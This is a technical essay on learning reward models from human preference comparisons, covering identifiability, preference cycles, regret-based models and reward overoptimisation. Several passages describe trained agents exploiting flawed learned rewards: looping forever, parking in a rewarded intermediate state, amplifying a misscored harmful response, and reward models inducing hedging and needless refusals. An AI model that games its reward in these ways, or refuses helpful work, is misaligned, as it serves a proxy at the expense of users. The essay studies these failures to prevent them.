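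With these thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has an average score of 1 and a spread of opinion of 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Bradley–Terry training would show that extra disagreement only as smaller gaps between scores. Fang and colleagues generated their labels automatically, for example from the scores of other reward models, so their zero and unit came from those models rather than from people answering the two questions.

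### Unanimous votes

If all 100 annotators choose A, the best fit would need $\sigma(d) = 1$, which no finite gap $d$ satisfies, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Glickman (2026) explains in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* that five wins out of five are enough to have this effect. The fitted scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Preference datasets often contain a single judgement per pair, so the responses to any one prompt rarely come close to meeting this condition.

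*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that in direct preference optimisation, reading one recorded choice as a 100% preference makes the reward gap between the two responses infinite and the rejected response's probability zero. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because an infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite.

In practice, the scores stay finite because a network uses the same weights for many responses, and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores. The gap between two scores therefore depends partly on those decisions. One of Glickman's remedies adds $\delta$ fictitious wins to each side. If A wins all five real comparisons, the gap is $\ln\frac{5+\delta}{\delta}$, which is 1.79 for $\delta = 1$ and 3.93 for $\delta = 0.1$. He also describes a "phantom player" with a fixed strength of zero, against which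 every competitor gets a fictitious win and a fictitious loss. This gives the scores a zero point, but a statistician chose it, and it doesn't indicate whether a response is good.

### Three ways to reach 75%

A vote of 75 to 25 gives a gap of 1.10 whatever the annotators are like, and three very different groups could produce that vote. The last two columns of the table show what to expect from annotators who rate honestly and take longer over close decisions.

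| Group | How they choose | Same answer when asked again | Ratings of strength | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | Everyone picks A 75% of the time | 62.5% | Mostly "slightly better" | Mostly slow |
| Two camps | Three quarters always pick A, one quarter always B | 100% | "Much better", in both directions | Mostly fast |
| Half indifferent | Half always pick A, half pick at random | 75% | Half "much better", half "about the same" | Half fast, half slow |

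Training leads to the same policy in all three cases. If that policy nearly always gives A, the people with a mild preference lose little and the half-indifferent group loses nothing, but a quarter of the people in the two camps consistently get the option they like less.

Asking annotators the same question again distinguishes these particular groups, but other mixtures of annotators can have identical repeat rates, as the earlier example with coin-tossers showed. Knowing who made each choice helps once the same people have judged several pairs. Suppose A is brief and B is detailed, and the annotators then compare another brief answer with another detailed one. A person's first choice may predict the second almost perfectly in the group with two camps, but it doesn't help predict the second in the group with a mild preference.

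Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without asking annotators extra questions. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on the psychological finding that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, and combines response times with choices to estimate utilities. This is harder to do for chatbot answers, because long responses take longer to read whatever the annotator thinks of them, and someone who clicks at random without reading answers very quickly without having formed a preference.

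### What unlimited comparisons would determine

How much could a developer learn with no limit on data? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer this for several kinds of data. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the thing the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. A reward function is only partially identifiable if other functions would produce the same data. This is harmless for the developer's purpose whenever

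$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The setting is an agent that moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never happen, because no data could provide information about them.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour of any length | Nothing |
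| Noisy choices between complete runs | Changes to the rewards that shift every run's return equally |
| Error-free choices between stretches of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The scale, and changes that shift every return equally |

The first result holds because, under the assumed noise, the log odds of a choice equal the difference in return times a known constant. Comparing a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero, therefore determines that step's reward. The empty stretch serves the same purpose as Rho and Lee's option to reject everything.

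For complete runs, one can assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum over a run, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every starting state, all returns shift equally and no choice between runs changes. For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the shift can differ between prompts without changing their choices. This shift is the same kind of prompt-dependent term as $c(x)$.

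Error-free choices reveal less about a reward function than noisy ones. An annotator who never errs picks A every time, whether A is better than B by 1 or by 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator picks A 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and practically always when it is 100, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real annotators' mistakes follow a different pattern, the calculated gaps will be wrong.

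Sun and colleagues reply that the sizes of the differences between scores are unnecessary, because a developer can find the best response with a reward model that only ranks responses correctly. This is true when a system writes 64 responses and keeps the top one, but not when it is trained with a drift penalty. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 10, but with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy gives the top response 67% of the time under the first set and 99.98% under the second.

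A developer also can't tell from a ranking of three responses whether always giving the middle one is better than giving the best and the worst half the time each. Choices between gambles could reveal this, but standard comparison forms don't include them. For example, someone who is indifferent between the middle response for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst values the middle response at four fifths of the way from the worst to the best.

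### Separating preferences from mistakes

Skalse and colleagues assume that the developer knows how preferences turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

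The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help. Consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and gets it wrong every time.

An explanation of behaviour combines preferences with a planner that turns them into actions. A short program can build absurd explanations from a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation also has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour, and the absurd ones are close to that minimum. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple.

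The argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, so it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined exactly what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing to how intricate human biases are.

In ordinary preference modelling, too, a reversed reward function can fit the comparisons equally well. The formula with a reliability number $k$ for each annotator, $\sigma\big(k\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$, gives the same result if the signs of every $k$ and every score are reversed. Developers rule out the reversed version by assuming that most annotators choose what they prefer. This assumption is surely right, but the comparisons don't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They note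 that people constantly judge one another's preferences and irrationality, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't make preferences unknowable, but developers have to supply some account of human error themselves.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out a version for comparisons. The log odds of choosing A are

$$\ell = \eta + \alpha\,\Delta,$$

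where $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem after full reflection, $\alpha$ is the attention the annotator gives to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default pull, such as a liking for a familiar layout. A 75% vote fixes only the total, 1.10. With full attention and no default, A is better by 1.10. With a tenth of the attention, A is better by 11. With a default of 2.10 and full attention, A is *worse* by 1. Xing proves that any reward function at all fits the data if the defaults may take any values.

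A nearly even vote is therefore ambiguous too. The responses may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that is hard to spot, such as a wrong dose. In the second case, even if the level of attention $\alpha$ is known and inattentive raters favor neither response by default, the number of votes needed to tell which response is better grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

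An observer can recover some of the missing information by making assumptions about how people err. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks over time, the observer can generally infer the favourite action in each situation and nothing else. If the person also errs more often when two options are close in value, the observer can estimate the whole reward function with bounded error.

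Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Swapping the order of two responses measures how much order affects annotators' choices, which is one part of their tendency to favor a response regardless of its content. Giving annotators more time or a fact-checking tool helps them notice differences. If the share preferring one response then rises from 55% to 95%, the difference between the responses was hard to see rather than small.

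### Preferences that go in circles

Some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. Each log odds is supposed to equal a difference in scores, such as $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, so the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Xing shows that scores exist whenever the log odds sum to zero around every loop. One can then set one response's score to 0 and find the others by adding log odds along any path.

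Suppose that 75% of people choose A over B, 75% choose B over C and 75% choose C over A. The log-odds around this cycle sum to $3\ln 3 \approx 3.30$, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires them to sum to zero. If each pair has the same number of votes, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, because the pattern is symmetric. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although a clear majority preferred one response in each.

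A group can produce such a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even if every member is consistent. If a third of the people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), under mild assumptions the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong (2026) adds in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model that distinguishes more responses can make the conflict worse. Some cycles disappear when a coarser model treats different responses as the same, but a model that separates them has to fit comparisons that no score can rank consistently.

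A single person's preferences can also form a cycle if they judge different pairs on different grounds. Someone may prefer the more thorough of two answers when their lengths are similar, but the shorter one when the lengths are very different. If answers A, B and C get longer and more thorough in steps small enough that only A and C differ greatly in length, this person picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

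Fitted scores can mislead even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In Xing's example, A is the best response and wins about 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, while B beats C 88% of the time because C's faults are easy to see next to B. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, or average win rate. This is 60% for A and 64% for B, so B scores highest even though it loses most of its comparisons with A.

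Xing also looked for cycles in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. Allowing for chance, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one, so a single score summarises these data very well. But the data compare whole models by pooling votes from many prompts and voters. Pooling could create cycles, as Xing notes, or average them away, so the result is weak evidence about responses to a single prompt. Researchers who worry about cycles have developed methods that learn from pairwise preferences without fitting a score.

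### Values without a common scale

Sometimes a person has no ranking of two options even after careful thought. Suppose a user asks whether their novel is ready to send to publishers. Response A is frank about the novel's weaknesses, and response B is encouraging. An annotator may find neither better, because A is more honest and B is kinder, and the annotator may have no way to weigh honesty against kindness.

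Being unable to choose between responses A and B differs from finding them equally good, and philosophers use small improvements to show the difference. Let A⁺ be A with a clumsy sentence fixed, so that it is slightly better than A. If A and B were exactly equal, A⁺ would be better than B. An annotator who still can't choose between A⁺ and B therefore didn't regard A and B as equal, and giving each response a single number can't represent that attitude.

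A form without a "can't compare" option records none of this. Suppose annotators pick A⁺ over A 95% of the time and split evenly on the other two pairs. The log odds around the loop add up to $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ rather than zero, so no scores fit exactly. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit puts B in the middle, with A⁺ about 0.66 above it and A the same distance below. The reward model then predicts that 66% of people prefer A⁺ to B, though they split evenly. If a policy starts at even odds between those two and is trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, fixing a sentence in the frank response is enough to make the policy give that response 99.9% of the time.

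A sceptic can say that one response is better and the annotators just can't tell which. Xing's formula allows for this, since a difference that nobody notices also produces an even split. More time or information should eventually help annotators tell which response is better if the sceptic is right, but not if the values have no common scale.

Developers can represent incomplete preferences by keeping several scores, such as one for honesty and one for kindness, and counting one response as better than another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. A⁺ is then better than A, but neither is better than B. Training on a single reward, however, requires someone to choose weights for the two scores, and these annotators have no weights to report.

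## Whether the learned score can serve as a reward

Scores must do more than fit the comparisons well if they are to serve as rewards. When a task takes several steps, the training algorithm adds up the rewards, so the scores must be quantities that make sense to add. Training also pushes the model toward the responses with the highest scores, so the scores must be right even for responses unlike any that annotators compared.

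### Return and regret

Christiano's team assumed that people compare two clips of behaviour, or segments, by the sum of the rewards in each, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care where a segment starts and ends.

Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people will split evenly between them, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

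Regret measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can still collect from state $s$. Here that is minus the number of steps to the goal. If every action has a certain outcome, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The segment towards the goal has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and the one away from it has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model puts the difference into the usual logistic formula and predicts that about 98% of people will choose the first segment, since $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$.

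Under its full definition, regret measures how bad a decision was, regardless of how luck affected the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high return but positive regret, because the ticket was a bad buy.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on preferences from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned the rules by driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50 and each move usually cost a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of path segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

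The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model, and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 57%, and the return model about 54%. Regret therefore describes these people better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in return, participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

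The team also trained agents on rewards learned from these choices. Both models led to near-optimal driving with several hundred comparisons or more, but with only 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often. The difference may be larger than this result suggests, because the team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the return model. Without those comparisons, agents trained on the return model's rewards drove worse than a random policy.

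The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. These participants had just learned the exact rewards, which other annotators rarely know. Later models make weaker assumptions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes "bootstrapped return", which is the reward within a segment plus the reward that a person *believes* will follow it. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that people understand what would happen if the agent they are judging carried on.

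People can also learn to choose in the way a formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed some participants each segment's return or regret and trained others to judge by one of them. Both methods brought choices close to the intended model. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some models and settings but not others. When people applied their training to a new task, they followed neither model, possibly because they were tired. The instructions and the interface therefore partly determine whether a comparison reflects return or regret.

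### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people choose by regret and a developer fits the return model, what does the developer learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the numbers are not rewards. They approximate the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest total an agent can collect if it starts with action $a$. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. On the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it costs 1 and the agent must pay another 1 to undo it. Adding up the advantages in a segment gives minus its regret, so fitting per-step numbers to choices based on regret recovers advantages.

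Using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, because the highest total reward from any state is then 0, and an agent gets it only by taking the best action at every step. Learning is also faster, because the reward for a single step is enough to tell whether the action was good.

Errors in the fit cause the problem. When both segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's number doesn't change any prediction, so here too the comparisons don't determine a zero point. The last two rows of this table therefore fit the same comparisons equally well.

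| Number used as the reward | Step towards the goal | Step away | Behaviour with the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 | Walk straight to the goal |
| Exact advantage | 0 | −2 | Walk straight to the goal |
| Advantage plus 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Pace back and forth forever |

In the last row, a step away and a step back earn 1 in total, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by never arriving. A large enough downward shift makes the agent end the task as soon as it can, even if it would do better to continue.

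Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared treating the learned scores as rewards to add up with simply taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods gave different results in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could gain by looping. Extending some segments past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0.

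The two uses gave the same result in the other 1,005 runs, which may help explain why the return model has worked well in practice even though it describes people poorly. But Knox and colleagues warn against relying on it, because arbitrary biases for or against finishing a task were still common.

### When a means is rewarded as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an AI can be misaligned if it mistakes what people choose as a means for what they want as an end. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that infers she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

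Their formal example has three states. The first has a reward of 0, and the agent usually waits there a long time before it can leave. It then passes through a second state with a reward of −1, reaches a third with a large reward, and returns to the first. If the wait averages 100 steps and the large reward is 1,000, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

Now suppose people like to see an agent one step from the prize, so the learned reward for the middle state is 50 instead of −1. That is still only a twentieth of the prize, but staying there forever earns a learned reward of 50 per step, while going round earns 10.3. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

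More comparisons would not correct this. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose by bootstrapped return and that each comparison shows two single steps from the same state. Under these assumptions, they prove that the standard fit with unlimited data gives each state its value $V^*$, plus a constant, instead of its reward.

This is consistent with the finding that advantages are harmless, although the two results seem to conflict. Leaving aside the reward for the step itself, an advantage is a *change* in value, so an agent gains by reaching a better position and loses by leaving it. If the reward is the value itself, the agent collects it again on every step it stays. When both segments start in the same state, their starting values cancel, so the developer can't tell from the choices whether they have learned values or advantages. Marklund and colleagues consider only rewards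 that depend on the state, so their fit has to produce values.

The example is deliberately extreme. It depends on a highly rewarding state that the agent can visit only rarely and a promising state where it can stay. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work, but the example does refute the claim that rewarding intermediate steps can only help an agent learn faster.

### Chatbots trained one turn at a time

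Ordinary chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't add up scores over a conversation. An annotator compares two single responses, and the training algorithm treats each response as a complete task. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero and ignoring everything the user might say next, which is a strange choice for a system that people use in conversations.

In their paper on advantage, Knox and colleagues offer a better interpretation. If annotators already consider where a response is likely to lead, the learned score is an advantage. The response with the highest score is then the best one, and the developer does not need to add up scores over the conversation. The code is the same under both interpretations, but this one requires annotators to foresee how the conversation will go, and they may be wrong.

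The difference starts to matter when a developer trains on whole conversations. Suppose a user wants help planning a trip, and annotators prefer a response that asks about the budget to one that offers a generic plan. The question scores 2, and a finished plan, which ends the conversation, scores 3. Choosing the better response at each turn works if a second question scores less than the plan. But if the developer adds up the scores and every further question also scores 2, ten questions total 20, while one question followed by a plan totals 5. The annotators valued the question because it would lead to a better plan, but the sum counts that value again with every further question.

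Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used comparisons of multi-turn interactions in training. Developers can use the regret model to learn rewards that can properly be added up, but it is hard to apply to large language models because the method has to re-estimate the best possible behaviour whenever the reward changes.

### Four senses of "reward"

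These mistakes are easy to make partly because researchers use "reward" to mean several things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes this "slippage" and lists uses of the word that include the following, which the grid example distinguishes.

| Sense of "reward" | On the grid |
|---|---|
| What is desirable in itself | Being at the destination |
| A training signal | Whatever number the algorithm receives after a step |
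| A shaping aid | Extra points for getting closer, to speed up learning |
| A definition of the goal | "Reach the destination in as few steps as possible" |

The "reward hypothesis", a standard idea in the field, encourages people to merge goals with reward. As quoted in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. The overview adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Researchers also use "goal" inconsistently. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that it can mean maximising return or an ordinary achievement such as grasping a spoon.

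Engineers who write a reward by hand can keep the task separate from the shaping that helps an agent learn it. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recommends first defining a reward that expresses the task faithfully, then adding shaping that doesn't change the best behaviour. An annotator's click doesn't separate the two. If the annotator chooses by regret, the click conveys both together, because shaping the true reward with $V^*$ produces exactly the advantage.

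A trained system also need not want its training signal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner imagines an agent rewarded for eating pizza. He would call it a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward acts on a network by changing its weights, and the network may end up with goals other than reward. The essay covers only certain common training algorithms, including the one used for InstructGPT.

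In RLHF, the reward model's score is a training signal. The claim that it also measures what is desirable needs separate evidence.

### Objective mismatch

A reward model is trained to predict comparisons but used to steer a policy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this an objective mismatch, a term taken from research on robots and other agents that learn to predict their surroundings. In that research, the model that predicts the next moment most accurately doesn't always lead to the best actions.

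Lambert and Calandra describe three connections that developers take for granted: between the reward model and the policy, between the reward model and the final evaluations, and between the policy and those evaluations. The reward models of the time agreed with held-out human choices only 60–75% of the time, and the evaluations covered only part of what people used chatbots for, yet engineers commonly assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Lambert and Calandra attribute wordiness, hedging and needless refusals to reward models that give too high a score to phrases that don't help the user.

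Some of a reward model's errors reflect disagreement among annotators, which no reward model could predict. If 75% of people prefer response A to response B, a perfect reward model still gets a quarter of those comparisons wrong. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't by itself show how far the scores are from what people prefer.

Direct preference optimisation ties the policy to the score, which removes the first connection, but the other two remain.

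### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm the mismatch does by using a model in place of human labellers. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then raised the proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and measured how the gold score changed.

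The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight). For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

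With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives the following:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

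Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a drift penalty to reinforcement learning worked no better than stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had drifted, whether or not a penalty had slowed the drift. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

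Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among responses with a high proxy score, a fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the apparent gain is real. If the two variances are equal, every extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. That is disappointing, but the gold score never falls. A falling curve therefore needs errors of another kind, for instance errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

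The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data. Any gap between the gold model and people would add to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

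Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}.$$

Under this rule, the permitted drift $K$ should grow in proportion to $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. To justify doubling $K$, a developer has to square $M$, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

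Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of more data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\ln M$ explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\ln M$ did almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the results are stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human choices or by training a policy.

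### Low average error and a bad policy

An accurate reward model can still have these problems, because accuracy is an average over the responses in a test set, and optimisation can find responses that the model scores wrongly.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times. Every other response deserves a score of 0 and gets it. The harmful one deserves −2, but the reward model gives it +2. The harmful response appears in about one in 5,000 pairs drawn from the starting model, so the reward model ranks at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful response by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and produces that response more than 99.99% of the time.

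A stronger penalty prevents this. With a weight of 1, the multiplier is only $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability of the harmful response stays below one in a thousand. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from the correct scores.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a given data distribution, a low enough error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are some realistic distributions where a reward model can have an error that low and a policy that is optimal under that model can still perform badly. Penalising drift doesn't remove the problem in general.

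Whether the learned score can serve as a reward depends on whether the comparisons cover the responses that training might favour. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds as long as the data cover the right responses. A pessimistic estimate lowers the score of a response when there is little evidence about it. In the example above, it would lower the score of the harmful response because that response is rare, but it would do the same to any equally rare excellent response.

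### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly may be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that how fast the policy learns depends on reward variance, which is how widely scores differ among the responses it currently tends to give.

In the simplest setting, the policy has one adjustable number per response. If it chooses between two equally likely responses whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the policy gradient towards the better one is $\Delta/4$. A gap of 0.01 therefore gives a gradient 100 times weaker than a gap of 1, although the ranking is the same. Multiplying every score by 100 would solve the problem in this case, but not if the reward model already uses most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the policy never writes. Any normalisation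 would then still leave the sensible answers bunched together.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long, while training with a very inaccurate one is fast if the model happens to score a good response far above the others.

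They also tested this on a small language model, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies, varying the share of responses that came from the policy. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. The table shows four of the signals, all on the same scale.

| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
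|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on none of them | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. With only six models, one of them squeezed on purpose, these results illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence of how often accuracy misleads developers in practice.

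Accuracy becomes more important as training goes on. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and could in some cases fall, as in Gao's curve. Training with accurate reward models also reached a given level of true reward with less drift. When a system only picks the best of several finished responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Later comparisons between benchmark scores and trained policies are also mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted results when systems picked the best of several responses, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with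 17 reward models and found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60%.

A reward model may also choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. But developers often have to choose between reward models about this close in accuracy, and a test that counts only correct verdicts does little to help them choose.

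## How one score combines people who disagree

A reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of who reads it. When annotators rank the responses differently, no set of scores can agree with all of them, so training has to combine the rankings by some rule. The Bradley–Terry fit combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule known since the eighteenth century, although developers rarely think of the fit as a voting rule.

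### Hidden context as a variable

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the problem by adding one variable. Response $A$ has utility $u(A,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, which the reward model never sees. The share of comparisons that $A$ wins against $B$ is then an average over $z$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(A,B,z)\big], \qquad O(A,B,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(A,z) > u(B,z) \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if they are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

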